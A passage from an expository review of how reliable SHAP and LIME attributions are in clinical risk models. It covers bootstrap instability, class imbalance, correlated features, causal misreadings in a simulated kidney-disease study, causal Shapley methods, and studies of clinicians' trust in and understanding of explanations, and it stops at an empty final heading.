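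Neither study used patient records, so the size of the effect in clinical models is unknown. But the mechanism does not depend on the kind of data. Clinical papers could easily state whether they grouped age, eGFR or blood pressure before calculating the attributions.

### Retraining on a different sample of patients

A hospital's dataset is one of many samples it could have collected. Researchers use the bootstrap to simulate the others. They draw patients at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, and then train the model again. Each new dataset includes about 63% of the original patients.

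Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, trained neural networks on 200 bootstrap samples of several medical datasets. One dataset, from the Framingham Heart Study, had 4,434 people and six features: sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. In one network, SHAP ranked the two blood pressures as the most important features. In others they ranked lower, sometimes at the bottom. A researcher who trained only one network could have concluded either that blood pressure is the main predictor of heart disease or that it hardly matters.

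The evidence is a chart and a short comment in an appendix, so it is hard to say how often the extreme rankings occurred. One reason to expect instability is that systolic and diastolic pressure tend to rise and fall together, and both tend to rise with age, so a network can rely on any of them and predict about equally well. Another is that the network was large for six features, with 2,561 adjustable weights, while a logistic regression would have had seven coefficients. The predictions were also unstable, with the risk predicted by an ordinary network differing from the median of the bootstrap networks by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The attributions have to add up to the predicted risk, so they can't all stay the same when it changes that much.

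Accurate predictions do not guarantee stable attributions. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to distinguish two types of leukaemia using 7,129 measurements of gene activity in each of 72 patients. In three splits of the patients into training and test sets, the model classified every test patient correctly, but SHAP's top three genes differed substantially each time. With so many genes and so few patients, several small sets of genes can separate the two types perfectly.

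### Rare outcomes

In many medical datasets, few patients have the outcome. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects explanations. They used British general practice records of about 1.4 million people, of whom 8,412 (0.6%) developed lung cancer. They trained three kinds of model on balanced data, in which half the patients had cancer, then on data with a progressively smaller share of cases, down to the original 0.6%. For 100 test patients, they compared the top ten features with those from the balanced model.

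For both LIME and SHAP, agreement with the balanced model declined steadily as cases became rarer. When cases made up 0.6% of the data, fewer than 10% of the listed features had the same rank. For one patient with lung cancer, LIME's coefficient for being over 73 was 0.15 in the balanced XGBoost model and 0.01 in the imbalanced one. The SHAP attribution for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

The rank measure counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If the tenth feature moved to first place and the other nine each moved down by one, the score would be zero, although the lists would have the same features in almost the same order. But Rai and colleagues also measured how many features the lists had in common, regardless of order, and that declined too.

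The attributions are smaller without balancing because the model predicts much lower risks, so SHAP has fewer percentage points to divide among the features. The balanced model's predicted risks are far too high for real patients, as were those of the kidney model trained with SMOTE. Balancing multiplies the predicted odds in Rai and colleagues' data by about 165, so a true risk of 1% appears as about 63%. They use the balanced model as their reference because many studies balance their data, but that doesn't make its attributions correct.

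The changes in ranking probably reflect a shortage of cases as well as imbalance. All the training sets were the same size, so if the balanced set used all 6,730 available cases and an equal number of other patients, a set with 0.6% cases would contain only about 80. XGBoost's predictions rose steadily with age in the balanced model but went up and down erratically in the imbalanced one, as one would expect from a model with too few cases.

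The comparison also lacks a control. Retraining the balanced model on another balanced sample would have shown how much the ranking changes without imbalance, and only a larger drop in agreement could be attributed to imbalance. The reported significance tests can't replace this control because they compare each model's agreement with perfect agreement, which retrained models are unlikely to reach.

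*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) also finds that imbalance can make SHAP explanations unreliable, but proposes balancing the reference data instead. This doesn't change the model or its predicted risks, but it does change the baseline. The attributions then explain why a patient's risk differs from the average in a group where half the people have the disease, which may not be the comparison a doctor wants.

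### Five models of hepatitis C

Researchers can also keep the patients the same and change the algorithm. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) trained five models on blood tests from 615 people to distinguish healthy controls from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis (scarring of the liver) or cirrhosis (advanced scarring). Three used decision trees (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). The other two were a logistic regression and a support vector machine, which separates groups by drawing the widest possible boundary between them.

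SHAP ranked AST, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release, first in all five models. The rest of the ranking depended on the type of model. Rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.96 between the tree models, but 0.52 to 0.64 between a tree model and either of the other two.

Part of the gap may come from the attribution method, because Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP with 30 summary reference points for the others. Running KernelSHAP on the tree models as well would have separated the effect of the method from that of the model. The high agreement among the tree models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because similar algorithms trained on the same patients can produce the same errors. Only 75 of the 615 people had any of the three diseases.

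LIME's explanations changed direction between models. For a representative patient with cirrhosis, the liver enzyme GGT counted towards the diagnosis in three models and against it in two. Salih and colleagues found similar reversals in their four heart attack models for alcohol, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation. The last two each counted towards a heart attack in one model and against it in the other three.

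Alalawi also counted how many of SHAP's top five features appeared in LIME's top five. The average ranged from 2.5 for the logistic regression to 4 for the random forest. Two lists of five features drawn at random from 12 would share about 2.1 on average, so the result for logistic regression is barely better than chance. But Alalawi compared SHAP's ranking across many patients and all disease stages with LIME's explanations of individual patients, and these can differ without either being wrong.

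### Intervals and averages

Statisticians usually deal with sampling variation by reporting an interval. For attributions, one can retrain the model on a few hundred bootstrap samples, calculate SHAP values each time, and report the range that contains, say, 95% of the results. In the Framingham data, such an interval for the rank of blood pressure might have run from first to last, and readers would have known not to interpret the rank.

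If a hospital already uses a particular model, the interval describes other models that the developers might have trained, so it does not measure uncertainty in that model's own attributions. The interval matters when someone wants to draw a conclusion about patients in general, for example that blood pressure is the leading predictor.

Global rankings need extra care because they use absolute values. A feature whose attributions are pure noise still has a mean absolute attribution above zero, so its interval may exclude zero even though the feature is useless. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) pointed out that no established way existed to construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute attribution, although papers report it very often.

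Retraining hundreds of models can be slow. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals for tree models that need no retraining, and checks whether features with wider intervals also have attributions that vary more across bootstrap samples. This check helps find the least reliable attributions, but it tests only how the intervals rank by width. They can be ranked correctly and still be much too narrow.

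Averaging many retrained models reduces the variation. Matijevic and Yau found that averaging 200 networks gave the most stable predictions, but they argue that the average is harder to interpret because the networks use the features differently. This objection seems too strong, because SHAP attributions are additive. With the same reference data and interventional SHAP, the attributions of the average prediction are the average of the networks' attributions. A doctor could see one plot for all the networks, and it would be much more stable than the plot for any single network.

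Matijevic and Yau instead train a single network with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the bootstrap networks:

penalised loss = usual loss + λ · average |log(bootstrap prediction) − log(network's prediction)|

A larger λ gives more weight to stability. In the Framingham data, the penalty reduced the average deviation from the bootstrap median from 8.8 to 5.7 percentage points without noticeably lowering the AUC. In a dataset of heart attack patients, the deviation fell from 5.9 to 1.9 points.

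It is less clear that the penalty stabilises attributions. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalised network with those of an ordinary one. The correlation was 0.92 for Framingham and 0.86 for the heart attack patients in the paper's results section (0.97 and 0.89 in its abstract), but only 0.53 in a third dataset, of seriously ill hospital patients. A high correlation means the penalty changed the attributions little. To show that it made them more stable, one would have to train the penalised network on several samples and compare its attributions between them.

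### Grouping correlated features

Much of the instability comes from features that can substitute for one another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows how SHAP's fixed total can make this worse. Suppose the attributions of two correlated features always add up to 10 points. If one gains a point, the other must lose one, so the gap between them changes by two. When the patient's data vary slightly, the variance of the gap is twice what it would be if the two attributions varied independently by the same amount, so the features can easily swap ranks.

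The obvious remedy is to report the total attribution for a group of correlated features. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), which applies SHAP to hospital data, adds up the attributions of weight, height and body mass index without retraining the model. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) found that grouping correlated features significantly reduced the difference between two models' explanations. Reporting one combined attribution for systolic and diastolic pressure might have made the Framingham rankings more stable, at least where the networks differed only in which of the two they used.

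A group's attribution can be calculated by adding its features' SHAP values or by treating the group as a single feature, and the two results can differ. For example, if a predicted risk rises by 30 points only when three findings are all present, SHAP gives each finding 10 points, so two of them together get 20. If those two are treated as a single feature from the start, the pair and the third finding split the 30 points equally, and the pair gets 15. *groupShapley* (2021) found in simulations that such differences are common when features in different groups are correlated or the model is not a simple sum. Papers should state which calculation they used.

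*GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features in patient data, scores each group of features by the average importance of its members. This may work well for selection, but using the average instead of the total would be a mistake in an explanation, because the six interchangeable genes described earlier would score only 2 points as a group, although together they account for 12.

Grouping hides which blood pressure measurement the model used. This often does not matter for questions about the disease, because the data could not separate the two measurements anyway, but the individual attributions still contain information about the particular model. Analysts should choose the groups before seeing the results.

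### RoSHAP

Xiang and colleagues proposed RoSHAP to rank features by how consistently they matter. It trains the model on many bootstrap samples. Each time, it adds up the absolute SHAP values of a feature over the patients left out of that sample. The score combines the results:

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the other totals, and s is the standard deviation. A feature whose total is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 50. If the total is zero in a fifth of runs and the standard deviation is 5, with the same median, the feature scores 16.

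Xiang and colleagues tested the score on 600 simulated patients with 1,000 features, of which only 10 were related to the outcome. RoSHAP placed eight of those 10 in its top 12, with either 1,000 or 10 bootstrap runs. According to the paper's table, a single run of SHAP placed five there (four according to the text) and gave the feature most strongly related to the outcome a score of zero. A single run of LIME placed six in the top 12.

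The test is good evidence against relying on a single SHAP run, but weaker evidence for the RoSHAP formula, because Xiang and colleagues did not compare the formula with a plain average of SHAP values over the same bootstrap runs. Most of the improvement may come from retraining the model many times, a benefit any averaging method would share. The researchers also vary only the data in their experiments and leave randomness in the training itself to future work.

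RoSHAP can also undervalue correlated features, which are common in medicine. Suppose two genes carry the same information, and each trained model uses one of them at random. Each gene then has a total of 12 in half the runs and zero in the other half, which gives it a RoSHAP score of 12. An unrelated gene with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, so it ranks well above both, although every model relies twice as heavily on one of the pair as on the unrelated gene. Grouping the two genes before calculating the score would avoid this.

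### Stable but wrong

None of these remedies can show that an attribution is right. An explanation that always listed a patient's features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable but would not explain the prediction. An exact calculation can also be consistently misleading. In the three-feature classifier described earlier, it always gives a SHAP value of zero to the feature that alone guarantees the prediction.

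Bootstrap intervals are also limited because every bootstrap sample comes from the same records. A well-known model associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia because patients with asthma had usually received aggressive care. Nearly every bootstrap sample would contain this pattern, so nearly every retrained model would give asthma a negative attribution, and the interval would be narrow and exclude zero. Collecting ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would narrow the interval further, even though asthma is not protective.

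Data from another hospital could expose the error. If that hospital gave patients with asthma no special care, a model trained there might assign asthma a positive attribution. In this case, the disagreement between the two hospitals' attributions would be more informative than the stable result from either hospital alone.

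## Simulated patients with known causes of disease

Doctors could recognise the asthma error because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. For most features in a clinical model, nobody knows enough about the causes of disease to check the attributions. In a simulation, the researchers decide what causes the disease, so they can check the attributions against those causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) did this for kidney disease in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

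Their simulated world works as follows:

- Smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease.
- Age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely.
- Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on kidney disease.

Carriero and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated patients to diagnose kidney disease in people already in hospital, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as predictors. The data did not include diabetes. When tested on another 100,000 simulated patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, so it was good by the usual standards. They then used TreeSHAP to explain it.

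| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None | Ranked first, raises the prediction |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the prediction |
| Smoking | Raises the risk, through hypertension | Ranked last |

### Smoking and the mediator

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Hypertension is the mediator between smoking and kidney disease here.

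Suppose 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have hypertension, and the risk of kidney disease is 25% with hypertension and 5% without. Smokers then have an average risk of 17% and non-smokers 9%, so smoking adds 8 percentage points. But smokers and non-smokers with the same hypertension status have the same risk. If hypertension is already an input, adding smoking status doesn't improve the model's predictions, and the model can give it no weight. Smoking would then rank low in SHAP, and someone who read the ranking as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that smoking has little effect on kidney disease risk.

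### Age and the collider

A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Hospital admission is a collider here because age and kidney disease both make it more likely. Studying only people in hospital distorts the relationship between the two, as these made-up figures show:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With kidney disease | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
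| Admitted, with kidney disease | 40 | 100 |
| Admitted, without kidney disease | 45 | 240 |
| Share of admitted people with kidney disease | 47% | 29% |

Older people have twice the risk of kidney disease, but they also go into hospital for many other reasons. A younger person in hospital is therefore more likely than an older one to be there because of kidney disease.

Selection does not always reverse a relationship. It does so here because kidney disease makes admission eight times as likely for younger people but less than twice as likely for older people. If kidney disease multiplied the chance of admission by the same factor at every age, the odds ratio for age would be the same among admitted patients as in the whole population.

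### Insulin and the confounder

Diabetes leads to both insulin use and kidney disease, so the two occur together even if neither affects the other. A common cause like this is called a confounder. The model had no record of diabetes, so it used insulin as a substitute. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably lose its importance if the data included diabetes. A doctor who tried to lower the patient's risk by changing the top-ranked feature would stop the insulin, which would not help the kidneys and would probably harm the patient.

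### A correct description of the model

SHAP described the model correctly in all three cases. The model relies on insulin, makes little use of smoking and predicts lower risks for older patients. These results answer only one of the four questions a clinician may ask, which is what the model used. Reading them as causes of the disease or as advice on treatment is an error.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research hub CHAI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but did so by using the patient's eyeball. The eyeball caused the model's output but obviously did not cause the tumour. The difference between these two kinds of cause is much easier to miss when the feature is insulin or blood pressure. The name "interventional SHAP" probably adds to the confusion, since the intervention is on the model's inputs and not on the patient. Günther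 and colleagues call it a common misinterpretation to read SHAP values as real-world causal relationships.

The surprising sign for age does not prove that the model is faulty, though it might make a doctor distrust it. In the hospital where the data came from, younger patients are more likely to have kidney disease, and removing age would probably make the predictions worse. The same model would fail in general practice, where older patients are more likely to have the disease. The sign is therefore a good reason to ask how patients were selected for the dataset and where the hospital plans to use the model. Checking calibration separately for younger and older patients in that setting would show whether the predictions are right.

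One simulation is enough to prove that an accurate, well-calibrated model can have attributions that contradict the true causes. The simulation had 20,000 patients and four features, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the contradiction. But Carriero and colleagues designed it to produce these three errors, so it can't show how often they occur in real models or how large they are there. It also didn't include human readers, so it can't show how many doctors would be misled.

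Real models are harder to interpret. They may have hundreds of features, and one feature can be a mediator for a second and a confounder for a third. Some features are also consequences of the disease, unlike the four in the simulation. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) reports that removing the kidney, urine and blood measurements from the UCI kidney data described earlier lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.89. Those measurements largely reflect disease already present. The attributions can also depend on how researchers fill in missing values, because the method used in that study estimates a missing test result from the patient's other features.

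### The same error with regression coefficients

A transparent model does not solve this problem. A logistic regression trained on the simulated patients would have learned much the same associations, and interpreting its coefficients as causes would be just as misleading.

Epidemiologists call this error the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which many papers list the coefficients of a regression. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Westreich and Greenland popularised the term in 2013. A regression adjusts every coefficient for all the other features in the model, but different causal questions need different adjustments. Estimating the total effect of smoking on kidney disease requires leaving hypertension out, while estimating the effect of hypertension requires including smoking if smoking also harms the kidneys in other ways. No single regression can do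 both, so *Reflection on modern methods* advises generally using a different model for each exposure.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from real regression models. The PREDICT model, based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, it estimates a risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the drugs to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. The likely reason is confounding by earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Such episodes lead doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raise the risk.

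A regression in a British study of more than 17 million people found that current smokers had a lower risk of death from covid-19 than non-smokers. The study warned against a causal reading, but van Geloven and colleagues report that the result almost led France to exclude smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so part of smoking's harm may have been attributed to that feature instead. Respiratory disease may also have acted as a collider. A non-smoker with the disease is more likely than a smoker with it to have another cause, such as a genetic weakness, which could itself raise the risk of dying from covid-19.

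### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Some researchers have tried to build causes into the attributions. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's rule but change the value function to

v(S) = average of f when someone sets the features in S to the patient's values, and the other features respond

Setting a feature's value here means intervening on the patient, so other features can change too. For example, making a person smoke can raise their blood pressure. A causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, determines which features respond.

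In the smoking example, suppose half the population smokes and the model uses only hypertension, predicting 25% with it and 5% without. The average prediction is 13%, so the attributions for a smoker with hypertension must add up to 12 points. Setting only smoking gives 60% of people hypertension and raises the average prediction to 17%. Smoking therefore adds 4 points when it comes first and none when it comes after hypertension, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 2 points.

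| Method | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 12 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2 | 10 |
| Causal, if smoking causes hypertension | 2 | 10 |
| Causal, if the two only share a hidden cause | 0 | 12 |
| Asymmetric, smoking first | 4 | 8 |

Conditional SHAP gives smoking 2 points under either diagram because it uses only the correlation. Causal Shapley values give smoking credit only if it affects blood pressure.

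The method in the last row comes from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). It keeps conditional SHAP's value function but counts only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. As a result, it drops Shapley's condition that features with equal contributions get equal shares. In the paper's model of income in US census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

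Neither method needs a complete diagram. Frye and colleagues' method needs only a partial order, such as age before education. Heskes and colleagues' method also requires knowing whether correlations between features with no known order come from a hidden common cause or from the features affecting each other. The *shapr* software can calculate both kinds of value, but the user has to supply this information. Carriero and colleagues point out that such diagrams are rarely available for clinical models with many features.

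Even with the right diagram, causal Shapley values would correct only one of the three misleading results in the kidney simulation, by crediting smoking for its effect through hypertension. Age would still lower the prediction and insulin would still raise it, because the model uses them that way. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) notes that causal and asymmetric Shapley values still typically explain a model's output.

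Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a test for diabetes. A patient ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, so glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the meal. By their formulas, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 97% chance of diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrate, but only about a 20% chance after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. A good model should therefore predict a lower chance of diabetes as carbohydrates rise at a given glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values and the causal values of Heskes and colleagues both give high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. In a second simulation, high body mass index appeared protective for a similar reason.

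Their own method, cc-Shapley, measures how informative a feature is about the disease when someone sets the other features instead of observing them. Carbohydrates then get zero, and high body mass index gets a positive attribution. However, the attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the prediction, and the calculation requires fitting models for every feature combined with every set of the others, which is more than ten million combinations for 20 features. The method also needs the causal diagram and assumes that no common causes are missing from it. In the kidney simulation, insulin would still get a nonzero attribution because the unrecorded diabetes links it to the disease.

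### Predicting risk under a treatment

A doctor deciding on a treatment needs to compare the patient's risk with and without it. Estimating both risks is called prediction under intervention, and *The risks of risk assessment* argues that any model meant to guide treatment should do this.

Two simpler solutions fail, the first of which is to train only on untreated patients. This does not give a new patient's risk if left untreated, because doctors had reasons for not treating those people. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of patients on heart-lung support machines. All 58 included only patients who received the treatment, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. The second is to leave treatment out of the model. The prediction then assumes that care continues as before, which was the problem with the asthma patients.

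In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built several models of ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of 4 million people in the UK. They illustrated the models with Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

| Model | Risk with blood pressure drugs | Risk without |
|---|---|---|
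| Ordinary prediction model | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug effect fixed from earlier research | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| The same model after Jane's pressure falls to 120 | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Using her pressure before treatment, at both visits | 13.01% | 17.54% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, as PREDICT does. Setting their effect to a value from earlier research, such as a meta-analysis of trials, corrects this at the first visit. But when Jane returns three months later, the model counts the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for her lower blood pressure. Entering her blood pressure from before treatment prevents this double counting.

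Another of their models, which can compare several treatments, estimates Jane's current risk at 16.88%. Her risk would fall to 10.74% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 120, to 12.64% with statins, and to 15.20% if dieting reduced her body mass index by 5. These figures are much closer to what Jane and her doctor need than a list of attributions. A SHAP plot of such a model would still not be causal. Carriero and colleagues note that the assumptions needed to estimate a causal effect typically hold for at most one feature, such as the treatment.

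The estimates are reliable only if the causal assumptions hold. Researchers who estimate treatment effects from patient records have to assume that, among patients with the same recorded features, treatment was as good as random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this assumption can fail when decision-makers acted on unrecorded information, such as their own impression of the person. Using effects from trials avoids some of this problem, but researchers then have to assume that those effects apply to the new patients.

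Sperrin and colleagues report good calibration for most of their models, but they used the same imported treatment effects to estimate what would have happened to patients under other treatments, so the test assumes those effects are correct. When they tried a method that relies on different assumptions, the model that compares several treatments appeared miscalibrated, and an attempt to estimate the treatment effects from the records gave effects in the opposite direction. They suspect unrecorded confounding, and too few patients stayed on some treatments for a reliable check. Van Geloven and colleagues want the final test to be a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes between hospitals that use such a model and hospitals that don't.

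## Studies of clinicians who were shown attributions

The kidney simulation did not establish whether a doctor would stop a patient's insulin because of a SHAP plot. Other researchers have shown explanations to clinicians. Many asked whether the clinicians liked and trusted the explanations, some measured whether clinicians moved closer to the model's advice, and a few checked whether their decisions were right. These results can differ, because a doctor may like an explanation but ignore it, or follow it and make a mistake.

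### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before operations. They read vignettes (short patient descriptions), made a decision about each, saw a computer system's advice and then decided again. The advice was the result only, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each doctor saw six vignettes with each type of advice. The order varied between doctors, so practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain differences between the three types.

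The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood and the system recommends six. If the doctor then orders four, the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
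|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all doctors (approximate) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP made doctors follow the advice more closely, and adding the clinical interpretation had a further effect of about the same size. But the experiment can't show what made the interpretation persuasive, because the interpretation added both medical knowledge and more material to read. The experiment also had no vignettes with the interpretation but without SHAP, which would have shown whether the plot was needed.

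Doctors can also accept advice that is wrong. If the patient in the example needed only two units, the doctor who moved from two to four made the decision worse, yet the weight of advice is still 0.5. A higher weight of advice is good for patients only if the system's advice is better than the doctor's judgement.

Doctors' ratings and their behaviour did not always change together. In surgical departments, satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18 to 26 to 31 points, but the weight of advice went from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Part of the rise in satisfaction was automatic, because doctors who saw only the result had no explanation to be satisfied with.

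### Liking and trust

Developers of clinical models sometimes ask a few clinicians to rate their SHAP plots. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave average scores of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in the predictions. The diabetes paper warns against treating such ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. The ratings also don't show what the same clinicians would have thought of the prediction alone.

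Clinicians who compare several kinds of explanation often prefer SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. The specialists compared SHAP with a counterfactual (a change in the patient's values that would change the prediction) and with Anchors, which gives an if–then rule. Most preferred SHAP because of its chart, though some were unsure what its units meant, which is reasonable because the same kind of bar can stand for percentage points or log-odds. The specialists liked the counterfactual because it suggested actions, but Haas and colleagues caution against deriving treatment from it. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians judging whether patients with covid-19 needed hospital care also favoured SHAP over a Bayesian network and a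 method called AraucanaXAI.

Clinicians have rated LIME much less often than SHAP. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten cardiologists and internists rated SHAP's global plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's local explanations 3.1. One clinician called LIME too technical for routine use without support. The comparison is uneven, because a global plot summarises many patients while a local explanation covers one. The clinicians also saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", which describes only how the model's output changes, although it sounds like a treatment effect.

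Presentation can matter more than the attribution method. In *CHiRPE* (2026), five clinicians rated several ways of presenting SHAP explanations of a text model. When scoring from 1 to 7 how well each fit the way they think about symptoms, they gave word-by-word plots 2.0 and a graph with a written narrative 6.0. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared a bare score, SHAP, and SHAP combined with fuzzy rules, which are if–then rules with graded terms such as "high". They preferred the combination in 30 of 42 choices. However, six of the 14 preferred SHAP alone for the high-risk patient, compared with one for the low-risk patient.

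Brown, Oguss and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems (*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 2026). Their neural network predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five invented patients, the clinicians saw attributions (from integrated gradients, not SHAP), a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. They rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2, and could revise their own list of the five most important features.

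| Average response | Attributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes made to the list of top features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions increased trust slightly more than the other explanations did, by 0.17 points more than counterfactuals and 0.21 more than rules on a five-point scale, after adjustment for factors such as order and profession. When the clinicians rated the three types again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. The attribution charts also showed an average of 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 for each of the other types, which may have made them seem more informative.

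Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to attributions. Their study suggests that clinicians prefer them, but it did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. All five patients were at high risk, so the clinicians never had to recognise a false alarm. Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 wanted only the few most important attributions rather than the full list.

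Evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, reviewed ten studies with practising clinicians. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on how clear and coherent the explanations were. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The reviewers also point out that more trust is harmful when the model's advice is wrong.

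*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2023) found no significant change in clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding when attribution charts were added to predictions of covid-19 risk. Most of the clinicians already responded positively to the prediction alone, and those with less expertise found it more helpful. The study's 2022 preprint also reports negative effects connected with confirmation bias for a substantial group. An attribution chart shows several reasons, so a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can usually find one that agrees with it.

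### Do people understand SHAP values?

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, measured participants' understanding as well as their opinions. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students predictions from QCancer, a regression model that estimates cancer risk. They compared SHAP charts with charts from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which changes one feature at a time to a baseline value and reports how much the prediction falls. As in the toy kidney model, these drops can add up to more than the risk being explained. For one invented patient in the study, whose predicted risk was 31.9%, the six largest Occlusion-1 values add up to about 108 percentage points.

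Participants saw Occlusion-1 as either a chart or sentences, and rated their own understanding from 0 to 10. The public rated the sentences 0.80 points higher than the SHAP charts (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.19), and the students rated them 0.67 higher (0.18 to 1.16). Occlusion-1 charts had no statistically significant advantage over SHAP charts in either group, so much of the sentences' advantage may have come from the text format. The study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the format, because Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP. They could not find a way to put SHAP into words that was both accurate and readable.

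The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the sentences 0.46 points more than the SHAP charts. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts 0.57 points more than the SHAP charts, but showed no clear preference for the sentences over SHAP.

Participants also had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For SHAP, the estimated odds correspond to about 32% correct answers among the public and 24% among the medical students. For Occlusion-1, the figures are about 24% and 39%. Although most of the students did not understand what the percentages meant, 86% could name the most important feature in at least three of the four explanations.

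The test was probably too strict on SHAP. One option marked wrong described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is close to the usual informal definition of a SHAP value. The correct option referred to a "representative importance" over different configurations of values, which is hard to recognise even for someone who knows the method. Still, these students had just read a description of the explanation, which a busy doctor may not have done.

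### Following the model's advice

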